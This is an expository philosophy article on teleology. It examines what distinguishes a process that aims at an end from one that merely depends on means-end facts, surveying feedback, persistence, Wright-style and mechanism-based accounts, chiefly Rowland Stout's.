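# What makes a process aim at an end, rather than merely depend on what would serve it

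## Aiming at an end and being affected by what would serve it

Teleology is the study of ends and purposes, and of explanations that appeal to them. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal, and philosophers have argued about the subject since at least Plato and Aristotle. A central problem is what makes a process aim at an end. Many processes depend on facts that matter to some end, but most of them do not aim at it.

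A thirsty person getting a drink is a clear case of aiming. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, the philosopher Rowland Stout (1991) makes it clearer by imagining that somebody has sewn the person's mouth shut. Drinking no longer leads to a quenched thirst, so the person gets the same result by taking in water another way, such as by intravenous injection.

Okrent's *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* asks how a lion differs from an iron bar. A lion hunting a buffalo may crouch, move left or circle downwind, and these movements all tend to make the lion more likely to eat the buffalo. Episodes of rusting share no such tendency towards an end, and the laws governing iron adequately explain them. The lion's ability to perceive its surroundings is less helpful in explaining the difference. If perceiving is just detecting differences and responding to them, the bar does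 it too, and more reliably, since it rusts whenever water vapour is present, while a lion that is sleepy or not hungry may ignore a nearby buffalo. Reliable response therefore cannot be what distinguishes a process that aims at an end.

### The terms

An activity's *end*, if it has one, is the state of affairs the activity is for, such as a quenched thirst. A *teleological explanation* explains an activity by its end, as in "she dug in order to reach water". The explanation need not contain the words "in order to". In *Teleology*, the metaphysician Matthew Tugby (2024) also counts "bees huddle together for the sake of keeping warm" as teleological.

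A *means-end fact* is a fact about what would bring an end about, or make it likelier, in the present circumstances. In an example from Stout (2007), *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, the only water is deep under a certain palm tree, so anyone who wants water has to dig there. This is a fact about the ground, and it would hold even if nobody believed it. Means-end facts also change as circumstances change. Once a person has stitches that prevent drinking, pouring a glass of water is no longer a way to quench that person's thirst.

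An activity shows *causal dependence* on facts about what would serve an end when differences in those facts affect how the activity goes. This can happen without any aiming, in which case it is *mere* causal dependence. For example, a shed's wooden door might swell and jam in damp weather, in a district where thieves work only on damp nights. The door jams just when jamming would keep the thieves out. But if the thieves switched to dry nights, the door would still jam in the damp, because keeping thieves out has no part in how wood swells.

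A process that merely depends on what would serve an end lacks a *constitutive* connection to that end. A feature is constitutive of something when the thing would not be what it is without it. Keeping to the rules for moving the pieces is constitutive of playing chess, but playing in a café is not. On this proposal, a process aims at an end when its working consists in producing what serves that end as circumstances change, and this is what makes it the process it is. Stout bases his account of mechanisms on a version of this idea. Without the responsiveness, what the thirsty person does would be a different process, perhaps a habit of lifting glasses, whereas the swelling of the shed door would be the same process even if there were no thieves.

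### Ends, functions and intentions

Having an end is different from having a *function*, though the two are easily confused. An item's function is what it is supposed to do, and it can fail to do it. Stout illustrates the difference with a hat. A man puts on his hat in order to look smart, and the hat has a brim so that rain will not drip down his neck. We explain the man's conduct by what putting on the hat is likely to lead to, whereas we explain why the hat has a brim by what a brim is good for. The brim itself does not aim at anything, and it would have the same shape in a country without rain.

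Theories differ on what gives an item its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who use functions to explain what thoughts are about usually take an item's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Tugby argues instead that an item has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to.

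Philosophers also disagree about where aiming starts. Okrent, following Aristotle, says that hearts act in order to pump blood, but distinguishes them from lions. A heart in good order always pumps, whereas a lion in good order hunts only some of the time, so something in the lion has to account for its having that goal now. Tugby thinks that the thermostats and snake plants in his examples are arguably goal-directed systems, while Stout denies that a computerised thermostat is one. Some of this disagreement is about words, but Stout wants a notion strong enough to support talk of purpose and agency, and it isn't clear that a notion covering every thermostat would be strong enough.

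An end need not be a conscious intention either. Butterfill (2001), in *Two kinds of purposive action*, describes people who notice that the last bus is about to leave and start running. They may feel only dismay and have no view on whether they are running to reach the bus before it leaves or to get the driver to see them and wait. Their running is still purposive. Butterfill adds that infants, dogs and rats fit their actions to a purpose but show no sign of reflecting on their reasons.

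Okrent allows that even simpler organisms, such as plants and wasps, act to achieve goals without having beliefs or desires. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses a dung beetle that takes its direction from polarised light in the sky, and defends a "field theory" on which goal-directedness requires no intentionality (mental states that are about something), either in the beetle or in the light that guides it.

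Habits and reflexes can also look goal-directed. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes them from goals by what happens when an agent learns something new. A runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching prevents it. The paper calls this capacity to combine with knowledge of the world "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior". The "perhaps" is sensible, since on Okrent's view a wasp may learn very little and still act for an end.

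### Why the future does not have to act on the past

Teleological explanations can seem to put the effect before its cause. If a woman digs at noon because of the water she reaches at two o'clock, the water seems to have caused her to dig before she reached it.

Stout replies that the explanation depends on a general truth about types, not on that particular future event. The general truth is that digging of this kind, in a place like this, leads to water, and it already holds at noon, before she lifts the spade.

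The sewn-up mouth does not bring the worry back, because the stitches are already there when the person passes over the glass and reaches for the drip. They affect what the person does now by changing what drinking would lead to later. Stout requires only that the circumstances that settle which act leads to the end exist before the act does. If unforeseen stitches go in afterwards, they come too late to affect the person's choice, and the person will have poured a glass of water for nothing.

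Tugby replies more briefly that the end may never arrive. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and a cut that never happens cannot cause anything. The same is true of activity. If the woman digs in the right spot and a neighbour calls her away just before she reaches the water, she was still digging in order to reach it.

Many philosophers would instead say that a *thought* of the water moved her, since her thoughts are in the present. Stout concedes that this avoids the problem, but he cannot use it himself because he wants the basic explanation to rest on facts outside the mind. His own answer seems to dispose of backwards causation. But he still has to explain how a truth about what digging leads to can affect what she does, since it does not push on anything as a spade does.

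### Three conditions

Three conditions narrow the acceptable answers. They come from separate literatures (on teleological explanation, action and biological function), and each excludes a case that the other two would allow.

The means-end facts have to explain the activity *proximately*, by helping to produce it now. A bird sitting on its egg doesn't meet this condition. Sitting is a good way to incubate an egg, and that presumably helps explain why there are birds that sit. But as Stout points out, the bird would keep sitting even if leaving the egg on top of a radiator were a much better way to incubate it, no matter how much evidence the bird had of this. So the fact that sitting is the best way to incubate the egg doesn't proximately explain why this bird is sitting.

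For a process to aim at an end, its dependence on facts relevant to that end must not work against it. Butterfill imagines Richard, who wants a subordinate to think well of him. He believes that she is very wealthy and that favouritism does not impress the wealthy. Yet the impression of her wealth, together with his wish for her good opinion, invariably drives him to do her favours. Suppose both beliefs are true. Then Richard's conduct currently depends, through his beliefs, on a fact that bears directly on his end, but in the wrong way, because her wealth leads him to do her favours and also makes them useless. Butterfill concludes that her wealth is not a reason for which Richard acts, even though he acts because he believes she is wealthy.

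This condition has to apply to a pattern of activity rather than to each act, or it would exclude too much. Okrent accepts that much of what agents do for the sake of an end is counterproductive. He requires only that most of what an agent does over time achieve its immediate goal.

The dependence must also pass through faculties, such as sight or memory, whose function is to make useful information available to the rest of the system. Imagine a barely conscious swimmer who wants to reach land. The current carries the swimmer north and puts only the northern beach within reach. If it had run south, only the southern beach would have been within reach, and the swimmer would have drifted there. So the swimmer's course varies at the time with what would serve the end, and this helps the swimmer reach land. But the swimmer has taken in no information about the current, and nobody would say that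 the swimmer was aiming for the northern beach.

Barandiaran and Rama give a different list in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. Their minimal requirements include that the start of an action should mark it out in relation to a goal, and that its execution should compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy. The compensation requirement is close to what the thirst example shows, but it concerns how an action unfolds, whereas the three conditions above concern how facts about means and ends come to influence the action.

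### What depends on the distinction

Stout thinks that a system that really adapts to the best way of achieving some result is thereby an agent with goals, and that it can be described as perceiving and reasoning. He admits that this is very difficult to prove, and tries to make it more convincing with a story about the Blob, an unknown creature or machine that appears in a back garden. When it is turned upside down, it finds a way to keep moving, and when it is dropped into the swimming pool, it eventually flaps its way out. So far it is as adaptable as a simple animal, and Stout thinks it is too early to speak of purpose. Then it seems to be heading for a bowl of milk, and it changes course when the householder moves the bowl. After this has happened a couple of times, it goes in the opposite direction, to a clump of bamboo, and breaks off a six-foot stem. When the householder next tries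 to move the bowl, the Blob jabs the householder in the shins and gets the milk.

By the end, most readers will have credited the Blob with a purpose and a plan. Stout thinks this is justified only if they have guessed correctly what lies behind the behaviour. The system "must actually be driven by rationality, not just seem to be so driven". Even a shed door's movements could look intelligent through a long enough run of luck.

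Okrent ties perception to goals in much the same way. He argues that we say the lion perceives where the buffalo is only because what the lion does next makes it more likely, given the buffalo's actual location, that the lion will eat it. Something without a goal, like the iron bar, can respond but not perceive. Belief is more contested. On the standard causal theory of action, which Stout associates with Donald Davidson, beliefs and desires make behaviour purposive, so an account of purpose has to start with them. Stout reverses the order and holds that we have no basis for ascribing beliefs to a system until we can say that its activity has a purpose.

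If, as Okrent holds, a capacity counts as perception only in something that already has goals, then perception cannot help to explain what having a goal is, and the condition about faculties risks being circular. One could instead identify the faculties by their function, as whatever is supposed to supply useful information, without yet calling them perception. That works only if one can say what a function is without mentioning goals, and Tugby thinks one cannot. The circularity may still be harmless if the goal that gives eyes their function is something like the animal's survival, and the end one is trying to explain is this particular buffalo.

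## Accounts that require only dependence on what the end needs

If perception and function cannot be explained without mentioning goals, a definition of goals that mentions neither perception nor function would be very useful. Several authors have tried to supply one since the 1940s. They hold that a system is goal-directed when its behaviour depends in a certain pattern on what some end needs, and they disagree mainly about the pattern. If one of them is right, causal dependence in the right pattern is enough for aiming.

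Three simple devices make good tests for a definition of aiming at an end. A thermostat wired to a heater keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back and settles at the bottom. If someone pours more water into one arm of a U-shaped tube, the level falls on that side and rises on the other until the two match. Few people would say that the ball or the water is trying to do anything, so a definition that includes them is probably too weak. People disagree more about the thermostat.

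### Negative feedback

The earliest of these accounts is Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which proposes to study an object through its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. It calls behaviour *active* if the object supplies the energy for it, and *passive* if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock, though designed for a purpose, does not, because its movement has no such final condition.

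They then reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*. The margin of error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the goal, controls what the object does next and restrains outputs that would overshoot the goal.

The thermostat and its heater are a textbook case. Whether the ball qualifies depends, oddly, on its history. A ball that rolls back straight after a push gets its energy from the push, so its behaviour is passive and the question of purpose doesn't arise. But an object can be active by using energy that it stored earlier. If someone wedged the ball near the rim last week and the wedge now slips, the ball seems to count as active, though it rolls exactly as before. The same goes for water that a valve has held up in one arm of the tube, once the valve opens.

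Tugby thinks that a ball in a bowl is clearly not a negative feedback mechanism, since it lacks anything like a sensor or a loop in which output returns as input. That may be right, but checking for these features means looking inside the object, which the 1943 method avoids. From outside, the force pulling the ball back grows with the ball's distance from the bottom, which looks a good deal like control by a margin of error. Two of the three 1943 authors, Rosenblueth and Wiener, later seem to have accepted such cases. Tugby notes that in 1950 they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples.

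Negative feedback may not be necessary for aiming either. Rosenblueth and colleagues note that a snake strikes at a frog too fast for feedback from the frog to correct the movement. They class the strike as purposeful but not teleological, though the snake is aiming at the frog if it is aiming at anything. They also describe patients with a damaged cerebellum who, when they try to drink from a glass of water, swing it more and more wildly as it nears the mouth. They attribute this to poorly damped feedback that amplifies errors instead of correcting them, yet the patients are surely still trying to drink.

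### Persistence and plasticity

Later authors emphasised two features of behaviour. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel calls behaviour *plastic* with respect to a goal if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistent* if, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to prevent the goal. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates this with the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release it.

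Nagel also gave a formal analysis, which Tugby reconstructs. Let $S$ be a system whose overall state consists of the states of its parts, and suppose that $S$ is in its goal state, $G$. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take $S$ out of $G$ if the other parts stayed as they were. $S$ is *directively organised* towards $G$ if, when a primary variation occurs, its parts change so that at some later time $S$ is still in $G$ or tending towards it. A similar clause covers changes in the environment. The wider the range of variations $S$ can compensate for, the more directively organised it is.

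A thermostat satisfies the definition because it turns the heater on when a draught cools the room. But a ball in a bowl satisfies it too, since the ball returns to the bottom from any point on the side, and after any push too weak to send it over the rim. So does water in a tube, which recovers its level in the same way. Bedau calls this the *equilibrium problem*, because almost anything that settles into a steady state will satisfy the definition. Nagel saw this and conceded that a concept covering so much would be superfluous.

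He responded by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent. Within limits, any value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls how much steam reaches an engine. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, no law of nature ties the spread of its arms to the engine's speed. For the ball, the laws of motion fix the displacing and restoring forces together, so the ball fails this requirement, and the water in the tube presumably does too.

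Bedau tries six versions of this remedy and rejects them all. One requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, but a pendulum on a rubber band meets that condition, because temperature changes the length of the band independently of gravity. Another requires two independent restoring forces, but a steel bob swinging above a magnet has them. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones is worse still. The two balance in a system that reliably corrects disturbances, so this version would exclude most systems that really do have goals.

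Nagel therefore allowed for a balance that the system itself brings about. If the governor is taken apart, the engine's speed no longer corrects itself. Bedau replies that if the bowl is shattered, the marble no longer returns to the bottom either. Finally, he considers whether the link between disturbance and response must be complex and indirect. His counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon over an electromagnet, on a rubber band whose temperature varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The link is complex and indirect, but the pendulum still does not aim at an end.

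### Taylor and Wright

Persistence and plasticity describe what behaviour looks like, whereas Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behavior* (1964) is about what explains it. According to Taylor, as quoted by Stout, a teleological explanation appeals to laws that make an event's occurrence "dependent on that event's being required for some end".

"Required" is a strong word. A thirsty person with a glass of water in one hand and a bottle in the other doesn't need either in particular. Larry Wright, who developed his account in the 1970s, asks for less. For Wright, a system S does B for the sake of G if and only if

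1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, also credits both clauses to Taylor, but the wording matters whenever there is more than one way to reach the end. Jonathan Bennett, in *Leibniz's Two Realms*, thinks Wright's formula captures biological function, where evolution usually makes clause 2 true, but he sees nothing properly teleological in that.

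Clause 2 excludes coincidence. The shed door tends to keep thieves out when it jams on damp nights, but that isn't why it jams. According to Stout, who takes the example from Andrew Woodfield, the clause does not exclude the U-tube. The level in one arm drops because its dropping tends to equalise the two levels. Taylor's condition also admits the tube, since the water in the other arm rises two inches when two are required and three when three are required. The same applies to the thermostat and to the ball, which rolls left when it has to go left to reach the bottom.

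A defender of Wright might read "because" more strictly, so that the act would not occur if it no longer tended to bring about the end. The thermostat fails this test, since its switch still closes after someone has cut off the gas. But so does a person who turns on the tap in order to get water, not having heard that the water is off.

Another difficulty concerns how the reason leads to the act. Stout imagines a man whose dirty dishes are a health hazard. The hazard affects someone else in such a way that they threaten to kill him unless he washes the dishes, so he washes them to save his life. He washes them because of the hazard, and washing them removes it, but he isn't doing it for the sake of hygiene. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right cause produces the right result in the wrong way. Neither Taylor nor Wright says which ways are the right ones.

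### Stout's reason for excluding the U-tube

Stout's analysis does not require an end to be worth something, though he thinks ends may have to be. The requirement would rule out level water as an end, because being level is of no value to the water. He finds it "rather brutally stipulative", and his main complaint is that it brings in agency before he has explained what agency is.

Stout's own diagnosis is that Taylor counts mere events as means. For Stout, a means has to be a process that leads to the end. Driving to Brixton is part of the way to get to Brighton, but the event of finding oneself on the A23 is not. In the tube, the water rising under gravity is the same process whether it rises two inches or three, and that process is the levelling itself. The water seems to adjust to what the end requires because the two rises are different events. Nothing in the tube is sensitive to whether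 the process is a good way of making the levels equal, so there is no separate means for the end to explain.

Stout raises an apparent counterexample, in which moving the white queen to B6 is a means of checkmating black even though that move is the checkmate. He answers that these are two processes that happen to coincide here. This is plausible for chess, because in another position the same move would not be checkmate. But water can also rise under gravity without levelling, if a stopper blocks the arm partway up. Stout could say that the stopper merely interrupts the levelling, and perhaps it does, but to say so he needs a theory of when two processes are the same.

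The same reasoning excludes the ball, because rolling down the side is part of settling at the bottom, not a means to it. It doesn't obviously exclude the thermostat, because burning gas in a boiler and warming a bedroom upstairs are separate processes. So Stout needs a further reason to deny that the thermostat has a goal.

### Registering the situation

Bennett's account, which goes back to 1976, ties an act to what the animal registers rather than directly to the facts. In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett explains that an animal has the goal of escaping from leopards if it acts in a certain way whenever it registers that doing so would get it away from a leopard, subject to complications he leaves aside. As long as registering can be mistaken, this account covers the person at the dry tap, who registers that turning it will produce water.

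Whether this account excludes the three devices depends on what registering is. If registering only means being in a state that varies with the situation, then the metal strip in a thermostat registers that the room is cold, and the ball's position on the slope registers which way the bottom lies. The heights of the water in the two arms would also count as registering, so all three devices would again qualify as aiming at an end.

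A system passes Bennett's further test if no non-teleological generalisation covers the same behaviour. The thermostat fails. Bennett observes in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that we can replace "the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees" with the statement that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. A single mechanism explains all of this, and the explanation needn't mention 68 degrees as a goal. The ball and the water fail even more plainly. A hunting lion presumably passes, since its various movements may have little in common except that each helps it catch the buffalo.

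This test is the most promising so far because it concerns what unifies the behaviour. But it seems to make having a goal depend on the number of mechanisms. An engineer could build a thermostat with ten switches that work on ten different principles, and it is hard to see why the extra nine should give it a goal.

### Absent ends and too many ends

A missile that misses its target because it follows a decoy still had the goal of destroying that target. A search can even lack a target altogether, as when scientists look for an element that doesn't exist. Tugby regards these cases as a more fundamental problem for the cybernetic accounts than the ball in the bowl. Those accounts identify a goal by the pattern of behaviour that reaches it, so when nothing is reached there seems to be no goal. Feedback accounts look especially vulnerable, since a system cannot receive signals from a target that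 isn't there.

Impossible ends are a problem for Wright as well. People have spent years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass. Nothing they did tended to bring this about, so none of it satisfies his first clause. It is also hard to say what Taylor could count as required for an end that nothing can achieve.

If behaviour can have a goal it never reaches, something has to settle which goal it is. Tugby's example is his baby son, who cries at night while his parents are asleep. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and since nobody came, what happened doesn't settle which. If a pattern of behaviour is all there is to having a goal, there may be no fact about which he wanted, rather than a fact we can't discover.

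What a process succeeds in maintaining doesn't always show which end it aims at. In normal conditions a thermostat keeps both the room and its own metal strip at a steady temperature, and it is persistent and plastic with respect to both. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the strip stays warm while the room goes cold. Most people would say that the candle made the thermostat fail to achieve its goal, though one could conclude instead that the goal was the strip's temperature all along.

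One repair is to define a system's goal by what the system *would* do. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. The door never opens, but the dog would leave if it did, and on this account that makes leaving its goal. But if it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold on its nose and stay where it is, and the test would then imply that it had been pawing at the door in order to stay in. Adding "provided that its goal does not change" uses the idea being defined. "In ideal conditions" seems to have the same fault, since ideal conditions are those in which nothing changes or thwarts the goal. And if the dog would leave because it wants to get out, then the goal explains what the dog would do, and not the reverse.

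Another repair is to require an inner representation of the goal. On this view, the position of the dial represents the thermostat's target, and so fixes its goal even if the room never warms up. The view also allows for ends that don't exist, because they can still be represented. But philosophers often treat the ability to represent what doesn't exist as a mark of the mental, and Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally has it.

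### Bedau on value

Bedau draws a more radical conclusion from the ball. He thinks the ball doesn't aim at an end because its behaviour isn't good for anything, so adding detail about forces and variables won't help. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine. In his sense, something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own, whatever anybody else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, though the whirlpool also needs water to continue.

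In support, Bedau describes two cases in which a marble in a bowl gains a purpose while the physics stays the same. In one, an animal's organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In the other, people use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. He denies that the larger surrounding system accounts for the purpose, since a complicated solar system can contain equilibrium systems without anything in it having a goal.

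These cases don't show that the marble aims at anything. It has gained a function, like the brim of a hat, but Bedau says only that it is now part of a goal-directed system, and the rest of that system is an animal or a person with goals of its own. Persistence and benefit together are also not enough for a purpose. Suppose that a marble happens to plug a leak in a bowl from which a bird drinks. However the bird knocks it, the marble rolls back over the hole, and this is good for the bird, but the marble does not roll back in order to keep the water in. Bedau can accept this, because he holds that value in "the right role" is at least part of what equilibrium systems lack, but he then has to say what the right role is.

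It's also doubtful that a goal must have value. Tugby mentions Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that persistently and plastically kills targets nobody intended. The weapon may benefit no one, but it still appears to be pursuing those targets.

### Guidance by larger structures

A defender of persistence and plasticity can also accept that the ball is goal-directed. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the ball has a little and a homing missile has a lot, and some researchers have tried to measure such differences. Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea accept even simpler cases. Their field theory, in *Agency as Internal Control*, treats persistence and plasticity as the signs of a goal-directed thing and explains both by a larger field that surrounds and guides it.

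They argue for it partly on engineering grounds. A dung beetle that relied on a stored map, or on a fixed series of muscle contractions, could go badly astray after one knock. The light of the sky is there wherever the beetle ends up, so the beetle can always use it to get back on course. When experimenters fitted dung beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not find their way from the dung pile. In an embryo, chemical gradients much larger than any single cell guide the cells in a similar way.

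The experiment is good evidence that the beetle needs the sky to keep a straight course, but weaker evidence about where the goal comes from, since Babcock and McShea accept that a field alone doesn't determine whether a thing inside it will be goal-directed. They also accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. That makes it hard for them to exclude the ball or the levelling water, and a thermostat in a room full of air should qualify too.

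Babcock and McShea say the rock lacks *agency*, which requires fields inside a thing that control its own parts. This distinguishes rocks from beetles, but not aiming from drifting. They count a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea as goal-directed away from the shore, even if the swimmer is struggling to get back and anyone watching would say the goal was the beach. Agency doesn't mark the difference either, since they hold that a bacterium wandering aimlessly has more agency than one climbing towards food, because nothing outside the wandering one is directing where it goes.

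### What is missing

A ball that rolls into a dent halfway up the side of the bowl stays there, because it would have to climb over the dent's lip to reach the bottom. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* states a counterfactual condition: if the goal had required a different act, then, other things being equal, the system would have done that instead. A cheetah chasing a gazelle satisfies this condition, since it would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left. The ball fails it, because it does what would get it to the bottom only where gravity makes it do so.

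The thermostat is a little better off, but if someone leaves a window open in January, it can only run the heater. Stout makes the point with the pancreas, which releases insulin in response to sugar in the blood. If someone is going to inject a strong glucose solution in a few minutes, and only insulin released now can prevent a fatal rise in blood sugar, the pancreas still won't release it until the sugar arrives. Making the pancreas healthier would not change that. A diabetic who knows about the injection can act in advance. The diabetic may be much less reliable than a pancreas overall, but Stout thinks the diabetic's failures to do what is needed can always be put down to something that went wrong, such as not knowing about the injection.

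Covering more cases would not by itself make the thermostat like the diabetic. An engineer could add a motor that shuts the window, but that would only let the thermostat cope with windows. Lions have limits too, so counting cases can't distinguish processes that aim at an end from those that don't. Each of these accounts requires an activity to vary with what an end needs, but none restricts enough *why* it varies. In a smooth bowl, it varies because downhill happens to be the way to the bottom, and at the sink, it varies because of a death threat. None of the accounts requires the constitutive connection that would make a process switch to a different act because that act had become the way to reach the end.

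## Processes whose way of working is to produce what serves the end

Rowland Stout developed the fullest account of this constitutive connection in his 1991 thesis, his 1996 book *Things That Happen Because They Should* and his 2007 paper on causality in agency. In the book, he argues that intentional actions are unique in nature in that they happen because they should. "Should" here is a matter of means and ends, so in this sense a burglar should wear gloves. Stout then has to explain how the fact that an action should happen can help to bring it about, and he starts with causation in general.

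### Mechanisms at work

Stout thinks many philosophers leave out how each cause produces its effect when they picture the causal world as a network of events and states joined by arrows that all stand for the same relation. Suppose the wind blows a window open, the window bangs into a button, and the button starts a tumble dryer with wet washing inside. The wind has caused the washing to be dry without drying it. Listing every event between the wind blowing and the washing being dry wouldn't explain why this doesn't count as the wind drying it.

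Stout adds the *mechanism*, which is anything that has a potentiality for certain results in certain circumstances. A *process* is a mechanism at work. He takes the idea from Aristotle, who described building as the fulfilment of what can be built. When the wind dries washing on a line, the results follow a characteristic pattern, in which the washing gets drier the longer it hangs and the stronger the wind, until it is completely dry. So for Stout the wind dries the washing if and only if the washing's becoming dry is part of the working of a drying mechanism that the wind embodies. The tumble dryer is also a drying mechanism, but the wind doesn't embody it, and a stronger gust would not have made the shirts any drier.

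A process in this sense is more than a series of events. If someone catches a ball halfway across a table, they interrupt a process that was already going on, but the event of the ball crossing the whole table never takes place. Stout concludes that whatever makes a process the process it is must be present the whole time the process is happening. For a spreading fire, this is a stretch of inflammable material, partly alight, with plenty of oxygen. While those conditions hold, unburnt material next to burning material will catch fire unless something interferes, such as a thunderstorm.

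If the neighbouring material stayed unburnt and nothing was interfering, Stout would conclude that no fire was spreading and that we had misidentified the process. A process's characteristic results are therefore part of what makes it that process, although something can still prevent them in a particular case. Likewise, if a process aims at an end, producing what serves that end is how it works when nothing goes wrong.

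### Intentional action and trying

When a person does something intentionally, Stout thinks, a mechanism is at work in the same sense. Its characteristic results are whatever should happen for the goal to come about. (The 2007 paper states this without arguing for it.) An agent intentionally brings about a result $G$ if and only if

1. a mechanism that the agent embodies is at work,
2. this mechanism characteristically produces whatever should happen, by some version of practical rationality, for $G$ to come about, and
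3. $G$ belongs to the working of this mechanism.

A version of practical rationality is a way of recommending actions, and it must include some reasoning from ends to means. Stout writes "some version" to allow for people who act on false beliefs or irrational goals.

An agent is *trying* to bring about $G$ when the first two conditions hold, whether or not the third does. A woman carrying a letter to the post box is trying to post it, even if a dog snatches it before she gets there.

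The goal needn't have a reason behind it. Stout might eat a banana without being hungry or even particularly feeling like eating one, but what he does is still sensitive to what it takes to eat a banana. Eating a banana is also different from getting it eaten, which he could do by giving it to his daughter. He suggests that $G$ should be the whole pattern of results that goes with eating a banana, including its passing through his own mouth.

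### The posted letter

Suppose a woman wants Mr X to get a letter from her. Posting it is the best way, so she posts it. Her mechanism seems to produce both her posting the letter and Mr X's getting it, because he will get it if the mechanism works properly. But the postal service delivers the letter, and Stout thinks it would be a disaster for his account if her mechanism therefore contained the postal service.

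His answer depends on how each mechanism varies with the circumstances. The postal service would deliver a letter to Mr X if he had a postal address, but not if he didn't. The woman's mechanism gets the letter to him in both cases, because if he has no address she does something else, such as giving it to someone who will take it round. So her mechanism needs to be sensitive to which of the available mechanisms would deliver the letter, and to set that one going, but it does not need to contain the postal service.

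A thermostat, like the pancreas, responds only to what has already happened, whereas the woman responds to what would happen to the letter if she posted it.

### Being driven by rationality

A system can look as if it works like this when it doesn't. The householder who watched the Blob break off a bamboo stem and defend its route to the milk has no idea what is inside it, but Stout doesn't think this matters. In one sense, people know how a pea-shelling machine works if they know that pods go in here and peas come out there when someone presses the button, even if they have never heard of the blades and the motor. The householder needs to know only in this sense how the Blob works, which is that its mechanism produces whatever is the best way of getting the milk.

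But the householder does have to be right about that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds, roughly, that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had them. Stout finds this basis rather arbitrary and wants the goals to depend on a fact about the mechanism. Imagine a second Blob that runs through a recorded list of movements, which by luck suit everything the householder does that afternoon. It fetches the same bamboo and jabs the same shins as the first Blob. If someone had cut down the bamboo the day before, the first Blob would have looked for a rake or a broom, but the second would still have twisted its pseudopodia around the place where the bamboo had been.

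Stout's example of a simple computer program counts against defending the second Blob by saying that it produces whatever gets it to the milk, on condition that nothing happens that isn't on its list. If a user types a whole number from 0 to 10, the program prints the same number, except that it prints nothing for 2. Stout denies that this is a mechanism for repeating any number from 0 to 10, on condition that nobody types 2. If the computer is unplugged, one can plug it in and it will do what the description requires, but one can't set it up with this program to repeat all the numbers. The condition that nobody types 2 removes part of the result that the mechanism is supposed to have.

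In 1991 Stout used this argument against expert systems, programs that applied stored rules to tasks like heating a large building. He argued that however many rules the programmer added, someone could devise a situation in which the program worked perfectly but did the wrong thing. But he thought purpose would start to seem attainable in machines if engineers combined networks that learn from failure, perceptual devices that test hypotheses, and internal trial and error.

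The argument also threatens to show that people lack purposes. Suppose that the woman posts her letter and the sorting office burns down that night. She couldn't have known that it would, and better eyesight or reasoning wouldn't have led her to deliver the letter by hand. If this gap is like the missing 2, then she has no purpose either. Stout responds that what is practically rational depends on the information available to the agent. That seems right about the woman, but a defender of the thermostat could then say that it does what is best given the information available to a strip of metal. Stout answers that a rule-bound machine has only fixed assumptions and never adapts to how the world really is. This requires a real difference between having a very long list of responses and being able to work out new ones. There probably is such a difference, but brains are finite too, and his number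 example doesn't show where to draw the line.

Stout's demand for a fact about the mechanism also keeps him from being a simple behaviourist. In *Philosophical behaviorism*, a review of Stout's 1996 book, Rachlin, a psychologist sympathetic to behaviourism, finds Stout cogent in not treating beliefs and desires as unobservable events inside the organism. Stout can accept that much. But behaviour alone doesn't settle what a process aims at, since the two Blobs behave identically all afternoon and only one of them is after the milk.

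### Deviant causal chains

The best-known example of a deviant causal chain is Davidson's climber. In Stout's version, a climber intends to drop a rope and so kill the friend on the other end. This intention makes the climber so nervous that the rope slips. The intention has caused what the climber intended, but the climber did not drop the rope intentionally.

A defender of the standard causal theory can add that the intention must cause the behaviour in a non-deviant way. Stout agrees. But this requirement is useless as an account of intentional action if the only way to tell whether a causal chain is deviant is to check whether the action was intentional.

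On his own view, the climber's case is like that of the tumble dryer. The rope slips because of the climber's nervousness, which characteristically produces trembling and a weak grip, whatever the climber is trying to do. If the rope had been knotted round the climber's waist, so that only cutting it would have killed the friend, a mechanism for carrying out the intention would have made the climber cut it, but nervousness would not have.

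The same reasoning applies to the man who washes his dishes under a death threat. The process at work produces whatever will save his life, so he would have left the dishes dirty if the threat had required that instead. Washing them removed a health hazard, but the process was not working to produce that result.

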